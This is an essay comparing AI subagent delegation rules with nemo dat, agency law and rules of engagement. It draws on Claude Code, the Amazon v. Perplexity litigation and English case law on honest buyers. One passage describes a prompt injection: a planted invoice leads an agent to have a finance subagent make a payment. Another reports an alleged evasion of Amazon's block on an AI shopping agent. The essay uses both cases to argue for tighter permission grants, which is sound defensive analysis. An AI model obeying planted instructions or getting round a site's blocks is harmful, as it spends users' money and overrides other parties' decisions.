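# Nemo dat, delegated authority and rules of engagement as precedents for chains of AI agents

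## Chains of AI agents and the rule that authority must not grow

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching files, running commands, sending messages or buying things, and carries them out through software tools. Many agents now delegate parts of a job to other agents, some of which delegate further. A common design rule is that the receiving agent must never have more authority than the agent that delegated the work. Property law, agency law and military command have had similar rules for much longer, and people in all three fields have had to decide when to allow exceptions.

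### How one AI agent hands work to another

Coding assistants show the practice most plainly. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about these tools, noted in March that most of them support it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user talks to one main agent. When a side task comes up, such as running a long set of tests, the main agent writes a task message and starts a second agent to do the work. The second agent normally sees neither the earlier conversation nor the files the main agent has read. It works from the task message and some standing project notes, then sends back a summary. By default it may start further agents, down to three layers below the main conversation.

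Each handover passes down both instructions and access. The first agent writes the instructions in ordinary prose, and nothing guarantees that its summary will include a limit the user typed. Access is mostly inherited, so the new agent gets the tools and permission rules of the conversation that started it, minus whatever the user has removed. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the guide to the same feature in the rival product Codex, describes a similar arrangement. The new agent inherits the user's sandbox policy, which limits what a program can reach on the machine, and Codex allows only one layer of subagents unless the user raises the limit. Agents in different organisations have no shared session to inherit from, so the first agent has to send a credential, such as a signed token, with the request.

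Claude Code does not strictly limit subagents to the authority they inherit from the main agent. A user can connect a subagent to an outside tool server that the main agent lacks. If a subagent running in the background asks for a permission and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the grant also covers the main conversation. In both cases the extra authority comes from the user. Another AI agent cannot grant it, because a message from an agent never counts as the user's approval. A subagent's report reaches the main agent under a header stating that any approval claimed in the report carries no authority from the user.

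### Terms, and a laboratory's purchases

The terms "principal", "agent" and "subagent" come from law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship in which a principal agrees that an agent shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. A subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do some of what the agent undertook to do for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Software is not a legal person, so these terms fit AI agents only by analogy.

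Computer scientists use "principal" more loosely than lawyers do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to every entity whose authority bears on an action, from the human user to the database at the end of the chain. The legal usage is more helpful here because it distinguishes the person whose wishes count from the software working for them.

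A chain is a sequence of delegations that starts with a first principal and runs through one or more agents. The root grant is the first grant of authority in the chain, from which all later grants derive. A permission leaves its holder free to do something, while a power to grant lets its holder give a permission to someone else. An agent can have one without the other. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents do with data, lists "delegate" as one operation among others. In its example, a coordinating agent may read, transform, transmit and delegate work on confidential contracts. It gives a formatting agent only "transform" and "transmit", so the formatting agent can do its job but cannot delegate it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, use the term "meta-permissions" for rules about what an agent may grant.

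Attenuation means passing on the same authority or less. Tomašev and his co-authors want a stricter rule, under which an agent may pass on only some of its permissions, never all, so that authority shrinks at every handover.

Suppose the owner of a laboratory assigns an AI agent to coordinate the spring's purchases. The coordinator may spend up to £10,000 with three approved suppliers (A, B and C) before 31 March. It may read the laboratory's accounts but not edit them. The coordinator appoints a purchasing subagent to choose and order reagents, and the purchasing subagent appoints a payment subagent to settle one invoice. The last two columns show two grants that the purchasing subagent might try to make.

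| | Coordinator (root grant) | Purchasing subagent | Payment subagent, rule obeyed | Payment subagent, rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | £10,000 | £4,000 | £1,200 | £1,200 |
| Suppliers | A, B, C | A, B | A | A |
| Must act before | 31 March | 15 March | 10 March | 10 March |
| Accounts | read | read | no access | read and edit |

The broken grant gives the payment subagent permission to edit the accounts, which neither the purchasing subagent nor the coordinator has. It looks sensible because someone has to mark the invoice as paid, and the payment subagent has the information on when the money has gone. A grant to pay supplier C would also break the rule. The owner approved C, but the coordinator left C out when it appointed the purchasing subagent, and each grant has to fit inside the one directly above it.

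### The rule and its proof

Describe each act in full, for example "pay supplier A £300 on 2 March". Let A₀ be the set of acts that the root grant permits, A₁ the set that the purchasing subagent receives, A₂ the payment subagent's set, and so on down the chain. The non-increase rule is then

Aₖ ⊆ Aₖ₋₁ for every k ≥ 1.

It follows by induction that no agent, however far down the chain, may do anything outside A₀. The claim is trivially true of A₀, and if it is true of Aₖ₋₁, it is true of Aₖ, because everything in Aₖ is also in Aₖ₋₁. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) gives the same argument in one line, as a string of subsets running back to the first agent. Much of the rule's appeal is that each check compares only two neighbouring grants, so nobody needs to see the whole chain to know that its last agent stays within the owner's limits.

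An agent that delegates authority can add conditions but cannot remove them. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) defines one grant as an attenuation of another when it permits no additional effects and keeps every obligation and constraint, though it may add more. If the laboratory owner had required a human signature on any order above £2,000, the coordinator could also require signatures on orders above £1,000 but could not drop the owner's condition. The paper uses the same induction to prove that delegation cannot amplify authority. The proof does not rely on agents having good intentions, but it does assume that every handover is an attenuation and that a checkpoint verifies the agent's credential and compares each action with the grant.

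Checking that one grant is a subset of another requires a way to compare them, which can be difficult in practice. In an example from *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of many agents, permission to read customer case 123 is narrower than permission to read all support records. A person sees that at once, but a program needs an explicit ordering. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which offers a framework for authorising AI agents, leaves that ordering to each field of use. The laboratory's limits are easy to compare because they are sums, dates and a list of names. If the owner had written "buy whatever the experiment needs", no program could reliably determine whether a subagent's instructions were narrower.

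The subset rule limits each agent separately, so agents that share a budget also need a shared ledger. If the coordinator appoints two purchasing subagents with £6,000 each, both grants fit within £10,000 and the rule holds along each branch, but the laboratory can end up £2,000 over its limit. Wei and Xiong give a simpler example, in which two agents that may each make one purchase will make two. *AOS* therefore also requires that the combined budgets of subagents working at the same time not exceed what remains of the parent's budget. The system must also update the balance in one indivisible step, or two subagents could both claim the last £500. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, needs a similar condition to prove that the damage a compromised agent could do never grows from one link to the next. Each new agent must start with its parent's past consumption already counted against it.

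Sometimes a subagent needs more authority than its parent has. *AOS* proposes getting a new grant from an independent authority rather than treating the extra permission as delegated by the parent. For example, the laboratory owner could directly give the payment subagent permission to edit the accounts. That permission would have its own root and would not pass through the purchasing subagent. The tool servers that a Claude Code user attaches to a subagent work this way.

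How widely engineers accept the rule is a little hard to judge. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed the literature up to the middle of 2026, described narrowing authority at each handover as an intuition shared by a few early sources, and warned against treating it as a settled consensus. Published agreement has grown since then. *AOS*, *DelegateGuard* and Wei and Xiong all presented versions of the rule between August and November, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends it to organisations whose agents deal with one another. It also recommends checking authority again at every sensitive action, especially after a delay or a handover, because an agent may have lost its authority since the last check. Most of these works propose ways to build systems, which is weaker evidence than a record of systems that followed the rule and stayed safe.

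### What an agent may do and what it can do

The non-increase rule limits what each agent is allowed to do, but an agent is often able to do more than that. In Claude Code, for example, a user can give a subagent no editing tool but still let it use Bash, a command line. The subagent can then change files by running a command.

Karp (2026), in an online discussion of computer security, used a database to illustrate the distinction. A user has permission to call a service. If the service updates the database in response, the user can cause the update, with or without any permission on the database itself. Karp calls this ability to cause the update "authority", as computer-security writers often do. Lawyers use the word in nearly the opposite sense. An agent's actual authority is what the principal has allowed, as the agent reasonably understands it.

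Even the obedient payment subagent in the laboratory may be able to alter the accounts. If the bookkeeping software posts an entry whenever a payment clears, every payment changes a record that the subagent isn't allowed to read. The owner presumably wants that, but would be less happy if the subagent could ask another agent with editing rights to change a figure.

Surapani and colleagues trace a path of this kind. A user asks an AI agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One of the messages contains a payment request planted by an outsider. The agent passes the request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the user's task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The credential identifies the caller but doesn't show that the user only wanted a summary. The service would have rejected a credential limited to the user's task, so the case supports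 the rule. It also shows that a limit stated only in prose gives little protection, because an agent can leave it out when passing on a request.

Muruaga points out that an agent allowed to read confidential documents and send email can combine the two permissions to leak the documents without exceeding either. A subagent that inherits both permissions can do the same, even if it passes every check that its permissions are a subset of its parent's.

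Wei and Xiong try to close the gap by writing grants in terms of effects: money spent, data disclosed and to whom, records changed. The subset test then applies to consequences, whichever tool produces them. This works only if someone has listed every effect each tool can have, which Wei and Xiong concede is the hard assumption. Laboratories, for example, buy from suppliers whose software they have never inspected.

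### Three older forms of the rule

Designers of AI agents have begun to borrow from human institutions. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw on research into how organisations delegate. *Overlaying Governance* starts from contract law, where delegating means transferring a duty to someone else. Property law, agency law and military command are closer to the problem, because each has rules meant to stop authority growing as it passes between people who cannot watch one another. The laboratory owner has the same difficulty, because the owner sees only the coordinator's final report and the payment subagent has never seen the owner's instructions.

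In property law, the rule is called *nemo dat quod non habet*, "no one gives what they do not have." A buyer gets no better title (legal claim to ownership) than the seller had, though courts and legislatures have made exceptions for some honest buyers.

Agency law requires agents to stay within their actual authority, and lets them appoint subagents only if they are authorised to do so. Yet it sometimes binds a principal to a bargain the principal never authorised, because the other party reasonably relied on the agent's apparent authority, which is the authority suggested by the principal's own words or conduct.

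Armed forces issue rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and how their members may use force. In United States practice, a subordinate commander may generally tighten these rules but must ask a higher commander before loosening them.

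## Nemo dat: why a buyer gets no better title than the seller had

The Roman jurist Ulpian stated the rule early in the third century: *nemo plus iuris ad alium transferre potest, quam ipse haberet*, "no one can transfer to another more right than he has himself." Three centuries later, the emperor Justinian's lawyers included it among the general maxims in the Digest, their collection of juristic writings (50.17.54). Ulpian's rule covers rights of any kind, but English-speaking lawyers mostly use the shorter phrase *nemo dat quod non habet* when somebody has sold goods without owning them.

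Britain and the United States have both put the rule into statute. Under section 21 of the UK Sale of Goods Act 1979, when a seller neither owns the goods nor has the owner's authority or consent to sell them, "the buyer acquires no better title to the goods than the seller had". Nearly every American state has adopted section 2-403(1) of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial dealings, under which a buyer acquires "all title which his transferor had or had power to transfer". The words "or had power to transfer" allow for people who can validly sell what they do not own. Both statutes also make exceptions for some honest buyers, but almost none of these apply to a stolen car.

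### A stolen car and four honest buyers

Suppose a thief steals a car and sells it to Ash for £6,000. Ash sells it to Bell for £7,000, Bell sells it to Cole for £8,000, and Cole sells it to Dunn for £9,000. All four buyers are honest. The thief had no right to the car that could override the owner's, so neither Ash nor any later buyer got one. When the owner traces the car to Dunn, Dunn has to give it up or pay what it is worth.

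The owner could sue Ash, Bell or Cole instead. In English law, a person who deals with someone else's goods as their own commits the tort of conversion, even if they act innocently. In *Hollins v Fowler* (1875), the House of Lords held a firm of brokers liable for cotton it had bought from a swindler and passed on to a manufacturer, although the firm had acted in good faith and earned only a commission.

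Dunn has paid £9,000 and has no car, but has a claim against Cole. Anyone who sells goods outright promises, usually implicitly, that they have the right to sell them. Cole, Bell and Ash each broke that promise without knowing it, so each buyer can recover the price from their own seller.

| | Paid | Received on resale | Refunds | Recovers | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn | £9,000 | nothing | nothing | £9,000 from Cole | none |
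| Cole | £8,000 | £9,000 | £9,000 to Dunn | £8,000 from Bell | none |
| Bell | £7,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 to Cole | £7,000 from Ash | none |
| Ash | £6,000 | £7,000 | £7,000 to Bell | nothing, because the thief has gone | £6,000 |

Ash ends up losing exactly what the thief gained. But if Bell is bankrupt, Cole bears the loss, because Cole has refunded Dunn and has no contract with Ash to sue on.

The leading English case on these refunds is *Rowland v Divall* (1923). Rowland, a car dealer, paid Divall £334 for a car and sold it to a customer for £400. Police then seized the car, which someone had stolen before Divall bought it in good faith. Rowland repaid the customer and sued Divall for the £334. The trial judge refused the claim because Rowland and the customer had had several months' use of the car. The Court of Appeal awarded Rowland the full price with no deduction for that use, reasoning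 that a buyer pays for ownership and Rowland had never received it.

The remedy for a buyer who gets no title can be generous. In *Butterworth v Kingsway Motors* (1954), a woman sold a car that she was still buying on hire purchase. The car belonged to a finance company until she paid the last instalment. After three more sales, it reached Butterworth, who drove it for nearly a year before learning of the problem and still got back the full price of £1,275. Shortly after Butterworth demanded the money, the woman paid off the finance company. The judge held that her payment had repaired the title of the buyers in between, who could then claim only for the car's fall in value. A later payment can thus cure a defect at the top of a chain of sales and change the rights of the buyers below.

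### Enforcement after the event

Nothing about the car prevents any of these sales. It starts for Dunn, and its British registration document names its keeper but does not prove ownership. The rule begins to matter when the owner turns up, possibly years later, and a court has to work out what title each seller had. Dunn's honesty is a defence to a criminal charge of handling stolen goods, but it does not improve Dunn's title.

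There is a reasonable case for being this strict. The owner had no say in any of the sales, whereas every buyer chose a seller and could ask questions. Sending the loss back up the chain also tends to leave it with the buyer who dealt directly with the thief. The result can still be unfair, since Ash may have been as careful as Dunn, and the loss moves back only if buyers can find their sellers, sue them and collect.

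Engineers who apply the non-increase rule to AI agents want software to check an act before it happens and refuse it if it breaks the rule. When the check is missing or faulty, the laboratory owner is in much the same position as the owner of the car. The purchasing subagent has no money, so any claim has to be against a person or a company.

### A title good against some people

English law usually treats ownership of goods as relative, so courts compare the claims of the people before them and prefer the better one. In *Costello v Chief Constable of Derbyshire* (2001), police had seized a car from Costello, who, the trial judge found, knew it was stolen. The police's legal power to keep the car had expired, and the true owner was not there to claim it. The Court of Appeal ordered the police to return it to Costello, because possession had given him a title good against everyone except the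 true owner and anyone claiming through that owner.

The statutory phrase "no better title" is accurate, because Dunn does get a title from Cole. It is the same weak title that the thief acquired by driving the car away, and each sale passed it on. If a stranger takes the car from Dunn's drive, Dunn can sue the stranger and win.

Authority in a chain of AI agents mostly lacks this ranking, because grants differ in how much they cover but not normally in whom they are good against. A payment subagent's credential either covers editing the accounts or does not, and holding it gives the subagent no claim of its own against a later comer. The upper limit in *nemo dat* therefore carries over, but the elaborate law on which of two claimants should win is much less relevant.

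### Selling a right and delegating it

Ulpian's sentence applies to both sales and delegation, but their consequences differ. Cole no longer has the car after selling it, whereas the laboratory's coordinator keeps its own authority to spend £10,000 after giving a purchasing subagent authority to spend £4,000.

A seller who has already sold a car normally has no title left to give a second buyer, so *nemo dat* by itself keeps the car from having two full owners. A coordinator, however, can give the same authority to several subagents without breaking the subset rule, which is why delegation needs a shared ledger. A delegator can also usually take authority back, whereas Cole cannot reclaim the car from Dunn after a change of mind. If Cole had owned the car, Dunn's title would survive whatever happened to Cole later. By contrast, if the laboratory owner dismisses the coordinator, the grants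 below it should lapse too.

Some arrangements in property law look more like delegation. A tenant with three years left on a lease can, if the lease allows it, sublet for two years and remain the tenant. A licence, which is a bare permission to be on someone's land or use their things, is closer still. English judges have held since *Thomas v Sorrell* (1673) that a licence makes an act lawful without transferring any property. A dinner guest has a licence to enter the house but may not send a colleague instead, even though the colleague would receive no more than the guest was offered.

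*Nemo dat* limits how much a person can pass on, so it does not help with the colleague, where the question is whether this person can pass on anything at all. That depends on what the host allowed. Much of what AI agents do for people relies on permissions of this sort, including permission to log in to a shop's website.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Does a customer's right to use a website include a right to send an AI agent? Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been litigating a version of that question since November 2025. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the user's own computer and fetches pages from Amazon as any browser would, and that the Assistant takes screenshots of those pages, sends them to Perplexity's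 servers and receives instructions on what to do next.

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that, by Amazon's account, Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it within 24 hours. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity was putting customers' data at risk and making the shop worse to use. Comet did not, for example, let customers add a product to an existing delivery. Perplexity suggested that Amazon had another motive, saying in a response quoted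 in Brittain's *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law* that AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising".

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. The federal Act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. Customers had agreed to let the Assistant into their accounts, so the dispute was over whether their agreement was enough. Amazon argued that it was not, and wrote in its complaint that a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" is still unlawful (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity replied that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details.

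On 9 March 2026 a federal district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order meant to keep the Assistant out of its store while the case went on. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted. She relied on *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc.* (2016), which concerned a company that used Facebook with its users' consent after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, compared the company to someone who wants to borrow a friend's jewellery from a safe deposit box but brings a shotgun to the bank. If the bank has barred that person, the friend's consent isn't enough. In the terms used for chains of AI agents, an Amazon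 customer would have permission to enter the store but no power to grant that permission to someone Amazon has excluded.

The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it within days and set it aside on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes this as the first ruling by a federal appeals court on how that Act applies to AI agents. The three judges held that it is the customer who accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Their two main reasons were that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and that the Assistant, "however advanced", was a tool and not a person to whom the Act could apply. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the Act could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access.

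On this view, the customer is the one who enters the shop and has not passed permission to anyone, so there is no chain to examine. The court therefore did not have to decide whether customers can pass permission on, which makes the ruling a weaker precedent for AI delegation than the headlines suggested. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open how other laws might apply to the Assistant.

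The reasoning may also be hard to extend to other products. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that AI agents increasingly run on their providers' machines. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer. Two agents could buy the same kettle for the same customer and get different legal treatment because one of them contacted Amazon from a data centre. Wu, a lawyer, would ask whose task the agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, the provider would presumptively inherit the user's authorisation, but only as far as the task requires. The provider would lose that protection if it used the session for its own purposes.

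The legal scholar Orin Kerr proposed a similar test for shared passwords in 2016, and returned to it in Reason's *AI Agents and the CFAA* after the judges heard argument in June. Kerr once gave an assistant the password to an email account so that she could collect students' assignments, and considers her to have been fully authorised while she did so. Under Kerr's test, someone who uses a borrowed password for their own ends is in the same position as someone who stole it. Kerr compares this to *Douglas v. Humble Oil*, in which an employee who had the key to the employer's house to feed the pets became a trespasser by using it to go in for another reason.

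This is close to the non-increase rule. The assistant gets part of the account holder's access, limited to what the job requires. But the test treats the two differently. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who took a bribe to search a database did not break the Act, because he was entitled to use the database. The access was his own, so his purpose was irrelevant. Purpose matters a great deal for a delegate, whose access comes only from the assigned task.

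Kerr and Wu explain well what an agent may do once the customer can send one, but they are less persuasive on whether Amazon may refuse to admit agents at all. Wu regards a ban on a particular tool as a limit on the manner of entry, which Amazon can enforce through contract and technical blocks but not through hacking law. Contract may be enough for Amazon's purposes. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and those terms already cover customers who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. A customer who sends the Assistant may therefore be breaking a promise to Amazon even without hacking anything. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, sees a problem whether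 or not such terms are enforceable. People risk liability for failing to check what a site allows if they are, and a site that has clearly refused AI agents is left without legal help if they are not.

The dispute gives designers a reason to make the power to delegate explicit, as *DelegateGuard* does. Amazon's customers and the courts have had to infer that power from a login page and conditions that few shoppers read.

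Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, but on 10 September the court left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the district court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. People who send Muse to the store now see a notice that an unauthorised AI agent violates the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

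## When an honest buyer gets more than the seller had

If the owner of the stolen car had instead left it with a dealer to sell, Dunn might have been able to keep it, even if the dealer had ignored all the owner's instructions. English and American law both let some sellers pass on a better title than they have. Most of these exceptions to *nemo dat* require that the owner willingly parted with the goods, but a few protect buyers even when the owner did not.

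In *Bishopsgate Motor Finance Corporation v Transport Brakes* (1949), someone who had a car on hire purchase, and so did not own it, sold it at Maidstone market to an honest buyer. The finance company wanted it back, but the buyer won under an old rule about open markets. Lord Justice Denning wrote that "two principles have striven for mastery" in English law. The first protects property by holding that "no one can give a better title than he himself possesses", and the second protects trade by holding that someone who pays for goods honestly, with no warning that anything is wrong, "should get a good title".

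Tettenborn (2018), in *Transfer of Chattels by Non-Owners*, calls Denning's statement "sonorous but ultimately vacuous". That is harsh, but the statement does leave out when each principle should take priority. Parliament and the courts have settled that question one exception at a time.

### Owners who let the goods go

An owner who misleads a buyer about who may sell the goods cannot later deny the seller's right to sell them. Lawyers call this estoppel, and section 21 of the *Sale of Goods Act 1979* preserves it. In *Eastern Distributors v Goldring* (1957), the owner of a van signed forms that made it look as if a dealer owned it, as part of a scheme to raise money. The dealer departed from the scheme, but the finance company that bought the van still got good title.

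An owner does not lose title just by being careless. In *Central Newbury Car Auctions v Unity Finance* (1957), a business let a swindler drive away with a car and its registration book, and still recovered the car from the company that later bought it. In *Moorgate Mercantile v Twitchings* (1977), a finance company forgot to enter a car's hire-purchase agreement in a trade register. A dealer checked the register, found nothing and bought the car. The House of Lords held, by three to two, that the finance company still owned it.

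The *Factors Act 1889* covers mercantile agents, people whose business customarily includes selling goods for others, buying goods or borrowing money against them. The owner must have consented to the agent having the goods, the agent must sell in the ordinary course of business, and the buyer must act in good faith, without notice that the agent lacks authority. If so, the buyer gets as good a title as if the owner had expressly authorised the sale. In *Folkes v King* (1923), a car owner told an agent not to accept less than £575. The agent sold the car for £340 and kept the money, and the owner could not get the car back.

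The Act gave the agent the power to pass good title to the buyer, but not permission to sell for £340. Section 12 states that nothing in the Act authorises agents to exceed their authority as between themselves and their principals, or excuses them for doing so. An owner can therefore sue the agent for breaking the limit while the buyer keeps the car.

Tettenborn notes that this protection applies only if the owner handed the goods over for sale or as security for a loan. If the owner left them to be repaired or hired out, the buyer loses, even though the buyer cannot tell why the owner left them.

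The same Act and the *Sale of Goods Act 1979* also protect people who buy goods from a seller who has already sold them to someone else but still has them. Suppose a gallery sells a painting to one customer, keeps it on the wall until the end of an exhibition, then sells and delivers it to another. The second customer owns it if they acted in good faith and did not know about the first sale. The Acts also protect people who buy from someone who has received goods under an earlier sale but does not yet own them. In *Lee v Butler* (1893), a woman who had agreed to buy furniture by instalments sold it before paying the last one, and her buyer got good title.

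Two years later, in *Helby v Matthews*, the House of Lords refused the same protection to a pawnbroker who had lent money on a piano. The customer had the piano on hire purchase and could return it at any time, so he had not "agreed to buy" it. Tettenborn says few would seriously defend that distinction. In 1964 Parliament protected private buyers of vehicles that the seller held on hire purchase, but not motor dealers. A company that supplies a van on a finance lease can still repossess it from an honest buyer.

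Fraud by the original purchaser creates another exception. A swindler who tricks an owner into selling gets a "voidable" title, which the owner may cancel on discovering the fraud. Until the owner does so, the swindler can pass good title to an honest buyer. But if the deception prevented any contract from forming, the sale is void and the swindler has no title to pass on.

In *Shogun Finance Ltd v Hudson* (2003), Lord Nicholls compared two Victorian cases in the House of Lords and found the distinction between them unconvincing. In one, a swindler ordered brass rivet wire on writing paper that advertised a large factory that did not exist. The manufacturer had meant to deal with the writer of the letter, so the contract was voidable and a later buyer kept the wire. In the other, a swindler obtained 250 dozen handkerchiefs by posing as a respectable firm called Blenkiron. That contract was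 void, and the honest buyer had to pay for the handkerchiefs.

He was in the minority. In *Shogun*, a swindler used a real man's driving licence to obtain a car on hire purchase and sold it to Norman Hudson for £17,000. The Court of Appeal's judgment, published by BAILII, records a finding that Hudson was careless but honest. The House of Lords decided by three to two that the finance company had made no contract with the swindler, so Hudson lost. American law protects the honest buyer even if the swindler lied about who they were or paid with a cheque that bounced, under section 2-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code (*Power to Transfer; Good Faith Purchase of Goods; "Entrusting"*), published by the New York State Senate.

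Courts still decide ordinary disputes on the basis of voidable title. In *Khan v Allana* (2025), an English court let the honest buyer of an Audemars Piguet watch keep it after an earlier owner gave a contradictory account of losing it and failed to prove theft. Qureshi (2025), the winning side's barrister, says in *Clean Hands, Clean Title* that the judge treated the title as voidable at most.

An honest buyer's title can also depend on whether the original owner had already cancelled the earlier sale, which the buyer may have no way to discover. In *Car and Universal Finance v Caldwell* (1965), the owner of a Jaguar learned that a swindler's cheque was worthless and told the police and the Automobile Association. The Court of Appeal held that this cancelled the sale, even though the swindler had disappeared and did not know, so a person who later bought the car honestly got no title.

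The American Code has a broader exception for goods left with a dealer. If an owner entrusts goods to a merchant who deals in goods of that kind, the merchant can transfer all the owner's rights to a buyer in the ordinary course of business, whatever conditions the owner and merchant agreed between themselves. Someone who leaves a watch for repair with a jeweller who also sells second-hand watches may lose it to a customer, though in England the owner would normally get it back.

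A buyer's trade affects how much the law requires them to check. Artnet News' *Art Law on Legal Title and Buyer Due Diligence* explains that a collector buying from an art dealer in the usual way need not investigate the dealer's authority, but another dealer must if there are questions about it. In *Porter v. Wertz* (1981), a New York gallery lost a Utrillo painting it had bought from a delicatessen employee. The employee was not an art merchant, so the exception did not apply.

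Under all these exceptions, the buyer can get a better title than the seller had, but no better than that of the person who let the seller have the goods. If a thief leaves a stolen watch with the jeweller, the customer gets only the thief's title, and the true owner can still recover the watch. Tettenborn gives an example of a further limit in long chains. A first seller delivers goods to a second on credit and keeps ownership until payment. The second does the same with a third, who sells to an honest buyer for cash. That buyer defeats the second seller's claim but not the first's.

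An honest buyer can also lose the protection because someone earlier in the chain was dishonest. In *Caldwell*, the swindler sold the Jaguar to another rogue, who then sold it to the honest buyer. Tettenborn points out that the honest buyer would have won if the swindler had sold to them directly.

*Application of English Law Act 1993* (1994), a comment on Singapore's adoption of English statutes, attributes several of these exceptions to relative fault, in that the owner trusted the wrong person. Tettenborn prefers to base them on consent, because an owner who hands over goods has chosen to take a risk, carelessly or not. He would replace most of the detail with one rule, under which an honest buyer wins unless the owner lost possession involuntarily. German law already has roughly this rule, and French courts have reached a similar result. When the British government proposed such a rule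 in 1994, critics called it an invitation to fraud. Tettenborn answers that, if they were right, dishonesty should be much more common in most of Europe than in England.

### Open markets

The rule that protected the buyer in *Bishopsgate* applied even if the owner had not entrusted the goods to anyone. Someone who honestly bought goods in "market overt", an established open market, got good title even if the goods were stolen. The goods had to be openly displayed and sold between dawn and sunset. The rule covered markets dating from before 1189 and those founded by charter or statute, but not car boot sales.

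The rule made some sense when goods seldom travelled far, because a medieval owner could search the local market and had a fair chance of finding stolen property before someone bought it. Horses could easily be taken further, and Parliament restricted the rule for them in 1588. By the 1990s, as Lord Oliver observed in Parliament (Hansard, 1994), a thief could steal something at lunchtime and have it several hundred miles away by sunset.

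A scandal at Lincoln's Inn, one of London's societies of barristers, hastened the rule's end. Thieves took portraits by Gainsborough and Reynolds from the Inn, and someone bought one by each painter at Bermondsey market for under £150 apiece. Lord Renton, who introduced the bill to abolish the rule, called the rule "a thieves' charter". Viscount Falkland described giving up on two of his late father's stolen miniatures because of it.

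The minister, Lord Strathclyde, agreed that the old rule had outlived its purpose but thought Parliament might extend it instead. When a thief disappears, either the owner or the buyer has to bear the loss, and owners are more likely to have insurance. In 1966 a law reform committee had recommended extending the protection to every shop and auction. Lord Donovan dissented, arguing that money could not really make up for the loss of an heirloom to theft. He also cited Lloyd's underwriters, who suspected that many innocent buyers had stifled doubts when they bought. Parliament abolished the rule through the *Sale of Goods (Amendment) Act 1994*, which took effect on 3 January 1995.

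### Money, notes and digital assets

Money is the strongest exception, because the person who loses it may have taken every reasonable care. In December 1756 William Finney posted a bank note for £21 10s, and a robber took it from the mail that night. The next day an innkeeper named Miller accepted it in the course of business from someone who looked like a gentleman. Finney had the Bank of England stop payment. When Miller presented the note, a clerk named Race refused to pay it or give it back.

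In *Miller v Race*, the clerk's lawyer argued that Miller could have no right by "the assignment of a robber". Lord Mansfield rejected the comparison with stolen goods. According to the edited judgment in *from contracts to money* (2006), an essay on the history of money, he held that people treated bank notes as cash, and that commerce required their currency to be "established and secured". An owner, he said, cannot recover stolen money once someone has paid it away "fairly and honestly" for value. Collusion would have changed the result, and he thought a note for £1,000 might have looked suspicious in an innkeeper's hands.

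A comparable rule applies to cheques, promissory notes and similar documents. A "holder in due course" is someone who takes such a document for value, in good faith and without notice of any defect. The holder takes it free of other people's claims to own it, and can demand payment despite most excuses for not paying. Suppose a bakery buys an oven with a promissory note for £5,000, and the seller transfers the note to a bank that becomes a holder in due course. If the oven proves useless, the bakery must still pay the bank, but can then pursue the seller.

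Forgery limits the protection for honest buyers, because under the Bills of Exchange Act 1882 a forged signature generally transfers nothing, even to someone who relies on it honestly. The protection can also harm borrowers. A borrower who pays the original lender without knowing that it has sold the loan note may have to pay the new holder as well. In 1976 the United States Federal Trade Commission largely removed the protection from consumer credit sales, so that a buyer with a defective product could raise the defect against whoever held the debt.

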